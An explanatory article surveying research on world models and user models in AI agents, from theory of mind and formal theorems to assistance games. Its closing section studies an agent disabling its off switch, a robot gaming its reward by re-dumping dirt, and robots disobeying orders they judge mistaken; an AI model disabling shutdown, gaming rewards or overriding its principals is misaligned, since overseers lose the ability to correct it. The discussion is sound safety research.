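# How AI agents model the world and the people they deal with

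## What it means for an AI agent to model the world and the people in it

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages or steering a robot. A world model is a structure inside the agent that represents the state of its environment and lets the agent predict the effects of an action. If the environment includes people, the model may also represent what they believe, want and know. One of these people is usually the user, who gives the agent its instructions.

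*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms hold "working models" of the physical world in their minds. An animal with such a model can test actions on it before acting and skip those that end badly. Craik's proposal combines a picture of how things are with a way of predicting what happens next. AI researchers have since used "world model" for each part separately, which causes a good deal of confusion.

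### State and prediction

The term "world model" can mean a representation of the current state, such as where the walls are or which pieces stand on the board, or a predictor that takes the current state and a candidate action and returns the next state. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024), a survey, sorts the literature into these two branches. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) covers only state and leaves the effects of actions to later work. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, starts from the predictor. It writes the predictor's core as p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_t), the probability of each possible next internal state z_t, given the previous state z_{t−1} and the action a_t.

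A system can be good at one and poor at the other. A video generator may produce convincing footage but lose track of whatever is out of view. A compact internal state may support good decisions even if it produces poor images. For planning, how a forecast looks matters less than how sensitive it is to actions. Chu and colleagues point out that if the forecast barely changes with the action, comparing "do A" with "do B" is meaningless. An agent that plans needs both parts, and "world model" in the full sense means both together.

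### Models that engineers build and models that training leaves behind

Some world models are explicit. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) split a game-playing agent into two networks. They first trained a large one to compress what the agent observes and predict how the game unfolds, then trained a small controller to choose actions with its help. The world model is easy to locate in this agent because the designers chose where to put it.

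An agent that has the component may still use it poorly. Chu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qian and others in which agents had access to a simulator. The agents rarely called it, often misused its forecasts, and sometimes did worse with it than without it.

Other world models, if they exist, are implicit, meaning that they form during training in a network that nobody designed to contain one. Engineers train a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, largely to predict the next word of a text. Whether it also forms a world model is an empirical question. Li and others trained a network on sequences of moves from the board game Othello and found that a simple mapping could recover the state of the board from the network's internal numbers. Later studies found that the same network also relied on brittle rules of thumb. So a system can have an implicit world model that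 explains only part of what it does. Other researchers seek to prove that sufficiently capable agents must contain a world model.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) examines whether language models, in learning to handle language, develop concepts of self and other, and of beliefs about beliefs.

### Ana's report

Suppose an AI assistant can see an office's shared drive. Ana files a report in folder A and leaves. While she is away, a colleague moves the report to folder B, and nobody tells her. The assistant now has to keep track of both where the report is and where Ana will look for it, which is still folder A because she has what psychologists call a false belief.

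The predictor half of the model has to say how each fact changes with what the assistant does:

| Assistant's action | Where the report is | Where Ana believes it is | Where Ana looks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B | A | A |
| Moves the report back | A | A | A |
| Messages Ana that it is in B | B | B, if she reads and trusts the message | B |

An assistant that modelled only files would predict the same outcome whether or not it sent the message, since the report stays in B either way. The reason to send the message is its effect on Ana, which is shown in the column about her.

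Psychologists named this ability "theory of mind" long before anyone expected it of software. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly, and because attributing them helps predict what others will do.

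*Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a research programme from Meta, applies this idea to machines. It defines a *mental world model* as an AI agent's representation of the mental states of human users or other AI agents. The model typically has four components: beliefs (what a person knows or holds true about the world), goals (the outcomes the person wants), intentions (plans for reaching them) and emotions, which affect how the person decides. A physical world model covers objects, their positions, how they move and what causes what. In an example very close to Ana's, one person in a dialogue is wrong about where an object is and another knows the truth. The model should detect the mismatch and predict how the mistaken person will act. The definition is an engineering target that lists what the model should contain, but it does not say how to check whether a given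 system has it.

"Social world model" is a slightly wider term for a world model that combines physical facts with people's beliefs, goals, relations and norms. In *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) define the state S of a physical world model as just E, the physical environment. With minds added, S = (E, M, O), where M is memory and O is observations, and what happens next to an agent depends on the actions of those around it as well as its own. Ana's M includes putting the report in A, and nothing in her O has since contradicted it, which is enough to work out that she will look in A.

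### People in general, third parties and the user

An assistant can model people in general, a specific third party, or its user. A general model, such as "people look for things where they last put them", could correctly predict where Ana will look even if the assistant knows nothing about her. A model of a third party is specific to that person. For example, if Ana never reads notifications, the assistant can predict that a message will not reach her before the meeting. A user model represents the person the system is dealing with right now. Ana is a third party when her colleague asks the assistant about her, and becomes the user when she types to it herself.

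The *Preface* to a 1988 special issue on user models dates their origin to either 1978, when Allen, Cohen and Perrault began publishing on dialogue systems that work out the intentions behind a speaker's words, or 1979, when Elaine Rich reported on GRUNDY, a program that recommended books. GRUNDY contained an explicit account of how personality traits affect what people like to read, and it made assumptions about how far each trait applied to the current reader. A list of facts about someone is a model in this sense only if the facts connect with each other, or with general knowledge, so that the system can predict something from them.

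Rich designed GRUNDY to build a model of its reader, but a modern chatbot may form a model of its user without being designed to. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) uses "user model" to mean a representation, inside the chatbot's network, of the person it is talking with. The user cannot see this representation, and it may be wrong.

### How the social world differs from the physical one

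Chu and colleagues name three properties that set social worlds apart: opacity, reflexivity and normativity.

Opacity means that agents cannot observe each other's mental states. The assistant can list the contents of folder B, but it has to infer what Ana thinks from what she has typed and done, and she may be joking, being polite or lying. Many physical facts are hidden too, but somebody can usually check them directly.

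A social situation is also reflexive, meaning that what people believe about it changes it. If Ana decides that her colleague hid the report on purpose, her belief doesn't move the report, but she may stop sharing her folders, which would change their working relationship whether or not she was right.

Norms also help an agent predict what people will do. If the office has a rule that nobody moves another person's files without saying so, knowing the rule helps predict that the colleague will send Ana a note, and that an explanation, an apology or a complaint will follow if no note comes. Chu and colleagues suggest that a simulator of social life should treat a story in which someone breaks a promise as implausible unless it also contains an explanation, a renegotiation or a penalty. Such a rule can only lower a story's score, because people do break promises, whereas a simulator of falling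 blocks can rule out any outcome in which blocks pass through each other.

These differences make social predictions harder to check. A physics engine can test a forecast about blocks, and running a program tests a forecast about its output, but no comparable test exists for a forecast about Ana. Yet leaving people out also makes physical forecasts less accurate. In *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) give the example of city traffic, where a model of how vehicles move will fail if it ignores stressed drivers and the norms of the road. They argue that physical models can predict how a system will evolve under given actions but cannot reliably predict which actions people will choose.

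### Looking inside a network

Researchers can look for an implicit model of Ana in a neural network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. They train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict some fact from those numbers. To do this, they run the network on many stories like Ana's, record the activations, label each story with the right answer ("she believes A"), fit the classifier, and check it on stories they held back. In *steering*, researchers change the activations while the network runs and observe the effect on the output.

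In a well-known case from 2017, Radford and others trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose activation tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when they held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. Li and colleagues treat the neuron as a small model of the writer's state of mind, but add that a later paper questioned its role in the network's predictions.

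### Three tests for holding a model

Philosophers and interpretability researchers have tried to say when an internal state counts as a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions: the state carries information about a feature of the world, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. In practice, these conditions reduce to three tests.

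Yetman uses mutual information to define when an internal state R carries information about a feature z. The formula is I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z), where H is entropy, the average surprise in observing a variable. If learning z makes R less surprising, R carries information about z. A successful probe is evidence of this. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that if representing the world were only a matter of carrying information, nothing special would stop language models from doing it. But a thing can easily carry information about something it doesn't represent. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it but isn't a map of the ink.

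Li and colleagues give a stricter test. Let α be the process that turns the world w into the network's input, f₁ the network's early layers, and g a simple function such as a probe. The network contains a world model if g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w), where φ is a simple map from the world to the feature of interest. For Ana, φ takes the whole office as input and returns "A". They also rule out two easy ways of passing. The model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could compute the answer directly from the input. If the story contains the sentence "Ana thinks it is in A", a probe that recovers "A" may be detecting only that sentence. The model is *emergent* only if the output the network had to produce does not already contain the answer.

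**The system uses it.** A network can carry information that its later layers ignore, so *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats a probe's success as an upper bound on what the network could be using. Researchers can test whether the system uses the information by changing it. If erasing it makes the system worse at the task, the system was using it, and if moving it closer to the truth improves performance, the system had been misrepresenting the facts. In Ana's case, changing the assistant's record of her belief from A to B should change its answer about where she will look, but not its answer about where the report is.

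**It predicts behaviour in new cases.** A lookup table could play perfect noughts and crosses, but Li and colleagues see no point in saying that it has a model of the game. The behaviour has to hold up when details of the situation change: different names, an email thread in place of folders, or an Ana who has heard only half the story. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes a related property called uniformity, which means that a system represents beliefs in the same way across subjects. Researchers who find the representation in one domain can then use it in another. Uniformity comes in degrees, and according to the paper, actual language models probably fall somewhere in the middle.

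Yetman holds that the four conditions are sufficient for representation but stays neutral on whether they are necessary, so failing one does not prove that a system lacks representations. A system that meets all four can still be wrong, just as someone who reads a good map upside down has a map but reliably gets lost.

Whether a model of a person is accurate is therefore a separate question, and researchers have rarely tested the most useful kind of accuracy, which is how well the model predicts a person's response to a chosen action. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) audited 113 works and could classify the main evaluation in 106. Of these, 25 tested whether a system could infer someone's current state, 40 whether it succeeded at a task, and 32 whether it could predict what came next in recorded data. Only 9 measured how a real person responded to an action that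 the system or the experimenter had chosen, and only 2 of those properly compared a forecast with the response. Those two works, one on an educational game and one on people's trust in a robot, did not use language models.

Recorded data cannot easily fill the gap. Jiang and Wang point out that negotiators may make concessions mainly when a deal already looks likely. A model trained on their conversations can then link concessions with agreement and still not show whether a concession would rescue talks that are going badly. Records give P(Y | h, a), the chance of response Y after history h and an action a that somebody chose to take. An agent deciding what to do needs P(Y | h, do(a)), the chance of Y if it sets the action itself. The audit covers one sample, so it cannot show how common the gap is across the field. Both qualifying studies turned up only in a later, targeted search, so there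 may be others.

### Whom the agent takes the user to be

To predict how the office assistant will respond to the message "Where is the report?", an observer needs to know who the assistant's user model describes, as well as the file listing and the assistant's instructions. If the model describes Ana, the assistant will likely reply that a colleague has moved the report to B. If it describes the colleague, the assistant can leave out who moved the report. If it describes a stranger at Ana's laptop, the assistant may refuse to answer.

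To predict the assistant's reply, the observer needs to know the assistant's actual model of the user, even if that model is wrong. If the assistant has mistaken the colleague for Ana, it will tell the colleague what the colleague has been doing, and an observer who knows only who is really typing will predict the wrong reply. The assistant faces the same problem with Ana. To predict where she will look for the report, it needs to know where she believes the report is, and it will be wrong if it relies on the report's real location.

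## Formal results on whether capable agents must hold world models

Researchers usually use experiments to find out whether an agent contains a world model, but part of the question can be settled by proof. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictor of its environment, which is what they mean by a "world model". The proof uses only the agent's choices, so it applies even when nobody can inspect the agent's activations.

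### The theorem

The environment is a *controlled Markov process* with finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition probability P is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues assume that these probabilities never change (the environment is "stationary"), that the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions, and that it always sees which state it is in.

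A goal is a condition on states and actions that the agent has to meet now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose depth n is the number of sub-goals in it. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent maps the history so far and the goal to an action. It doesn't have to be optimal, but for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible robot deals with the machine 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time.

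For any such agent with n greater than 1, the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, and the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.9 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.14 at depth n = 11 and 0.045 at n = 101. Greater depth can make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, gives the same bound of 0.045 if the guarantee extends to goals of depth 901.

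For rare events, however, the error can be larger than the probability itself. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, it can reach 0.015. A capable agent may therefore know almost nothing about rare events.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof gives a procedure for inferring the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose Ana replies to each of the office assistant's reminders on the same day with probability p, and an observer wants to know p. The observer gives the assistant a goal it can meet in either of two ways, by getting at most r same-day replies to ten reminders or by getting more than r. Each alternative requires a different first action, so the first action shows which one the assistant is pursuing. The observer repeats this for every r from 0 to 10.

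Say p is 0.9. At r = 8, "more than 8" succeeds with probability 0.74 and "at most 8" with probability 0.26, so a perfect assistant chooses "more than 8". At r = 9, the probabilities are 0.35 for "more than 9" and 0.65 for "at most 9", so it chooses "at most 9". From this switch, the observer can work out that p lies between about 0.84 and 0.93. A less than perfect assistant may switch a little early or late, which is why the bound loosens as δ grows.

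Each reminder adds two sub-goals (reaching the moment to send it, then getting the right outcome) and the opening action adds one, so ten reminders make a goal of depth 21. With δ = 0 and N reminders, the bound reduces to √(P(1 − P)/N), which is the standard error of a proportion estimated from N real reminders.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents broke the theorem's assumptions, because at every depth they failed completely at some goals. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√n. The environment was very small, though, and Richens and colleagues leave scalable versions of the procedure to future work.

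A second theorem gives the opposite result for agents that care only about the next step. They may have world models, but their competence doesn't prove it. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If a phone call gets an answer from Ana 90% of the time and a message 20%, the assistant calls. It also calls if the figures are 51% and 50%. Because the choice is the same in both cases, nobody can recover the probabilities from it. The best possible error bound is 1, which gives no information.

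### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never randomizes and always sees the state. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

Randomizing might look like a way to do well without knowing much. It isn't, provided δ is below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin between "at most r" and "more than r" succeeds half the time whatever r is. That is always at least half the best achievable rate, and the tosses reveal nothing. An agent with a lower δ has to lean towards the likelier alternative whenever the gap is wide, and the observer can look for the r at which the lean reverses. With N repetitions, the error is at most

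√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For P = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and N = 50 (again, goals of depth 101), this is about 0.085, nearly double the figure for an agent that never randomizes.

The extension to hidden states is odder, as Cifuentes admits. The theorem holds even if the agent can't tell any two states apart. This is because the goals in the proof don't penalize delay, so moving at random is an optimal way to carry them out. Only the first action requires thought, and for that the agent needs to know only which alternative is more probable. The goals also refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not always need to know the real probabilities, and it would need to know nothing about them in a world where every state looks the same.

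Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. "At most 8 replies out of 10" covers many possible sequences of replies and silences, but a goal can use just two: r replies in a row or a single silence. With p = 0.9, a perfect assistant prefers 21 replies in a row (probability 0.109) to one silence (0.1), but prefers the silence to 22 replies (0.098). This switch shows that p is between about 0.897 and 0.901. The error falls as log n/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem.

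### When the environment includes a person

An assistant's environment includes its user, so the theorem also yields a limited kind of model of the user. If the states record what Ana types and opens, the transition probabilities are the chances of her responses, such as a 0.9 chance that she opens folder B after a message saying the report is there. An observer could extract that number from a sufficiently capable assistant.

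A number like this does not represent what Ana believes. She might open B because she trusts the message, or because she opens every link anyone sends her. The two explanations imply different numbers elsewhere in the table of responses, for instance after a message she has reason to doubt, but nothing in the table would connect that entry to this one.

The original theorem doesn't apply if the state includes Ana's beliefs, because the assistant can't see them. Cifuentes's version allows hidden states, but the goals would then include "make Ana believe that the report is in B", and somebody would have to check whether the assistant had succeeded.

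The proof treats ten reminders as independent trials with the same probabilities, but people also learn. By the tenth reminder, Ana may be annoyed or may have set up a filter. A modeller can restore constant probabilities by making her memory part of the state, so that "has received nine reminders" and "has received none" are different states. But the theorem also requires that the assistant be able to return to every state, and it can never return to the one in which she has received none.

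The assumptions fit better when an assistant deals with many users in turn. The situation of sending a first reminder to a new user then recurs, and the probabilities an observer could recover would describe how new users respond on average. This model of people in general can be accurate but still wrong about Ana.

### A model that an outsider can extract

Even for physical environments, the fact that an observer can extract a world model from an agent doesn't show that the agent uses one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous lookup table, compiled by somebody else with the help of a good model, would satisfy the theorem even though looking up an entry involves no modelling.

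The extracted model also describes the real environment, whereas an observer who wants to predict an assistant's next reply needs the assistant's own picture of the user, including any mistakes in it. Richens and colleagues offer a variant of the theorem for this case. If the agent achieves goals nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its errors. However, the variant assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem proved.

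The gap matters for an old argument in robotics. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from loops of sensing and acting without an internal picture of the world. An office assistant built this way would look through the folders each time it needed a report instead of remembering where the report is. A later history of the idea, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks's complaint that critics often took his paper to advocate no representation at all. It also quotes his account of traditional AI, which expected an objective model of the world with separate entities that the system identifies and tracks over time.

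Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, since no agent can become general without learning what a world model contains. The theorem is a strong argument against skipping that learning, but a weaker one against Brooks's claim about mechanism, because a set of well-tuned reactions could carry the same information without the agent ever consulting it as a model. Brooks's strategy is particularly weak with people, however, because an assistant can look in folder B as often as it likes but can't look up what Ana believes, and asking her may change what she believes.

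### The good regulator theorem

The idea that competence implies a model dates back at least to 1970, when Conant and Ashby set out to prove it for regulators in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, from a thermostat to a control tower. They concluded that model-making was "compulsory", and that the brain must model its environment insofar as it is a successful and efficient regulator.

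The setting consists of events S in the system, responses R by the regulator, and outcomes Z that depend on both. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z, a measure of how much the outcomes vary. The outcomes need not be desirable, so a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 45 °C would count as optimal. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event, so that R = h(S) for some function h, which they call a model. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another for the same event, it could lower the entropy by shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall, so it is not optimal. If several responses to an event lead to the same outcome, varying among them adds needless complexity.

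This definition of a model requires very little. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that a regulator that copies its input to its output would qualify. Richens and colleagues add that h could be a constant, giving the same response to everything. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system perfectly, which removes most of the reason for having a model. Conant and Ashby themselves conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are "unnecessarily complex", and that a system whose statistics drift slowly needs a model that changes with it.

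Wentworth repaired the theorem by asking what a regulator has to remember. The regulator receives information in two rounds. It stores something after the first, and the second determines which of many tasks it will face. It should store as little as possible while still deciding optimally. If the tasks are varied enough that any two different states of knowledge would require different decisions in at least one task, the regulator must store, in some encoding, exactly the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each state of the system given the first round of information.

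This version can apply to people's beliefs because it allows the state to be hidden. Suppose the assistant reads the morning's messages, may keep only a short note, and learns in the afternoon what Ana's colleagues want from it. If some of their requests depend on where Ana thinks the report is, the note has to include a probability for what she thinks. But the result assumes perfect decisions and minimal memory. A chatbot that keeps the whole conversation can reread it, so it has less need of a note.

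*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) instead weakens the meaning of "has a model" until the theorem holds for every good regulator. It calls an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that may accompany it within that set, and treat the list as what the agent "believes". The paper proves that these lists update consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new list includes every environment state that the old list and the reading allow.

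A doorstop passes this test with one internal state, and therefore one belief that never changes. A detective also passes, but the beliefs an observer attributes to the detective narrow with each clue. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the observer chooses the interpretation, and they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must begin by building a model. Their contrast between the doorstop and the detective also applies to how assistants model users. An assistant that greets everyone with the same sentence has a single fixed belief about them, however well the greeting works. The interesting cases are those where the attributed belief changes with evidence about the user.

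### Inferring a mind from behaviour

None of these theorems shows that a capable agent must represent beliefs under realistic conditions. Researchers who want beliefs in a model generally write them in, and the standard way to do so is *inverse planning*. Planning goes from beliefs and goals to actions, and inverse planning goes back from observed actions to the beliefs and goals that would explain them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, base it on a principle of rationality, which is the expectation that people will plan approximately rationally towards their goals, given what they believe. Bayes' rule does the inversion:

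P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state)

Suppose a coding assistant starts with a 0.3 probability that its user is a novice. The user asks how to open a terminal window, which a novice would do with probability 0.4 and an expert with probability 0.05, since experts rarely need to ask. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for a novice and 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 for an expert, so the probability of a novice rises to 0.12/0.155, or about 0.77. Then the user correctly uses a piece of jargon that experts would use half the time and novices a tenth of the time, and the probability drops to about 0.41.

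The assistant can now forecast how the user would respond to something it has not yet tried. If a terse answer would be enough for 90% of experts and 20% of novices, the probability that it will be enough for this user is about 0.62. A table of past responses gives no such forecast for an untried action. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) made this kind of forecast a central use of the method. After inferring someone's goal, the model predicts what that person will do in a new situation or when the constraints change.

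The answer depends heavily on which explanations the assistant considers. An expert writing a guide for beginners might also ask how to open a terminal. If such people make up 5% of users, taken from the experts' share, and ask this as often as novices do, the first question raises the probability that the user is a novice to 0.70 instead of 0.77. An assistant that never considered this explanation would be overconfident, and applying Bayes' rule would not correct the error.

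The method extends to goals that concern other people. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) used it to infer whether one agent is trying to help or hinder another, which requires a model of what the other agent wants. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes Bayesian methods as the mainstream way to handle uncertainty about minds. Its first principle is that experience should keep updating a machine's theory of mind. The novice example breaks this principle because it treats the user as a permanent novice, but a user who gets good explanations will stop being one.

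Each of these models also covers only the situation its author wrote it for. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, compare such a model to a diagram of one circuit, as distinct from the theory of electromagnetism. They propose treating a theory of mind as a small programming language for modelling any particular situation, with built-in words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". Their example is a working language called memo, which several laboratories already use.

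### Beliefs about beliefs

Inverse planning explains what somebody has done. An agent that also has to act must combine such inferences with its own planning, while the other person may be forming a picture of the agent. *Interactive POMDPs* formalize this situation. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes an agent that can't see the true state. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities with every observation, and uses them to choose its actions.

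In a textbook example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize worth 10 points is behind the other. A player who opens the tiger's door loses 100 points. Listening for a growl loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. With one move left, opening a door has a higher expected score than listening only if the player is more than 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other door.

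Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, explain that when a second player may also open doors, an ordinary POMDP has to treat that player as noise, for instance as a fixed 10% chance per turn that each door opens. Growls become less informative, because the tiger may have moved since the last one. Worse, the first player can never learn anything about the second, because the noise is a fixed part of the environment.

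Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi instead make models of the other agent part of the state. An *interactive state* pairs a physical state with a model of the other agent. Some of these models are simple, such as "picks actions at random". Others, which they call intentional, describe the other agent as having beliefs and preferences and choosing rationally. Those beliefs can be about the first agent's beliefs, so the models come in levels. A level-l agent's interactive states are IS_l = S × M_{l−1}, where S is the set of physical states and M_{l−1} is the set of level-(l − 1) models of the other agent.

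In the office, a level-1 assistant represents where the report is and where Ana thinks it is. A level-2 assistant also represents what Ana thinks the assistant believes. This matters if Ana knows that the assistant can see the shared drive, because she will then take its silence as a sign that nothing has moved.

*Multi-Agent Decentralized Belief Propagation on Graphs* (2020) states that the formalism assumes an agent can't directly observe or change another agent's model. Under these assumptions, the assistant can change Ana's beliefs only through what she sees and reads, and has to infer the result from what she does next.

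The number of states grows very quickly with each level of nesting. Suppose the assistant tracks the probability Ana assigns to the report being in A, in steps of a tenth. With two possible locations and eleven possible probabilities, a level-1 assistant has 22 interactive states to consider. For a level-2 assistant, Ana's belief is a distribution over 22 such states, which gives about 89 million states at the same precision. If the nesting never stops, no algorithm can compute the exact solution, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define versions with a fixed number of levels as a basis for approximations.

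*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces the computation to polynomial time by predicting the other agent's intentions as though that agent could see the true state. This works well when the other agent has good sensors. It would fail for Ana, who didn't see her colleague move the report, because it would predict that she looks in B.

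## Arguments over whether an AI agent should model people

Safety researchers disagree about whether an AI agent should model people. Supporters argue that an assistant has to infer what people want, mostly from what they do. Critics argue that the same knowledge makes an agent better at fooling people and makes its work harder to check.

### Learning what someone wants

People are bad at stating their goals precisely. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook's example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again, over and over.

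Alternatively, the robot can watch someone and infer her *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes by how much she values them. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*, a close relative of inverse planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in the simple version. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts her reward function will try to get coffee for itself. An easy fix is to give the robot the goal of satisfying her instead. Second, the method assumes she acts as if nobody were watching, but someone who wanted to teach the robot would slow down, explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare coffee.

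Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a game between two cooperating players, now usually called an *assistance game*:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. The human sees θ and the robot doesn't, but both know how likely each value was.
2. Both players see the current state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did.
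3. Both score the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.
4. The world moves to its next state, and the players choose again.

The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn without being told to, because both score higher if the robot finds out θ. There is always a best strategy in which the robot's choices depend only on the current state and its probabilities for θ, so those probabilities are the only user model the robot needs.

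In one of their examples, the human makes two office supplies and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.53 and the robot initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.06. The robot concludes that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 47.7 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1 from her own work, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her total rises from 48.76 to 51. To take the hint, the robot has to model her as someone who is trying to tell it something.

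Solving such games takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced it by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In the larger games that could then be solved, the human still taught and the robot still interpreted her actions as teaching. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended the approach to a Minecraft-like environment with about 10^400 possible goals.

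### Why an uncertain agent may accept correction

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) shows how uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

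Suppose the office assistant is considering deleting an old folder. It estimates a 70% chance that this would help Ana, with a value to her of 10, and a 30% chance that it would harm her, with a value of −20. Deleting the folder without asking has an expected value of 1. If Ana knows which case she is in and chooses well, asking her has a value of 10 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an expected value of 7. So the assistant does best by asking and leaving its off switch alone.

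The general theorem is that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The human's decision is useful to the robot because it depends on what is good for her. If the robot modelled her as pressing the button at random, it would have no incentive to wait, because waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. So the argument depends on the robot treating her as a person with reasons for what she does.

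It also needs her to be fairly reliable. If Ana makes the wrong call with probability e, asking is worth 7 − 13e, and the assistant should still ask unless e is above 46%. A more confident assistant should tolerate much less error. If it is 99% sure that deleting the folder would help, it should ask only if it expects her to be wrong less than about 2% of the time. Not asking is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

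Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because the agent would no longer know which actions were worth proposing. In the game, the human's decision is also the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

### When the agent's picture of the person is wrong

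Suppose Ana actually errs 1% of the time, but the 99%-confident assistant estimates 5%. It will delete the folder without asking because that is the right choice by its own calculation, although asking would have been better for her.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied mistakes of this kind with a robot that infers a human's preferences from their orders and acts on its estimate. With a correct model, the best such robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and better if the orders are sometimes mistaken. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the correct orders.

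The effect of a wrong model depended on the error. Misjudging how error-prone the human is changes what the theoretically optimal robot does, but it doesn't affect a simpler robot that picks whichever preferences best explain the orders. Leaving out something the human cares about was more serious. In simulations, it made the simpler robot less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes the human would have done better with a robot that always obeyed. Including irrelevant features made the simpler robot more obedient, and it still learned the right preferences eventually.

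Milli and colleagues also propose a safeguard. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and checks how many of them its model can explain when each is taken alone. If the model often fails, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

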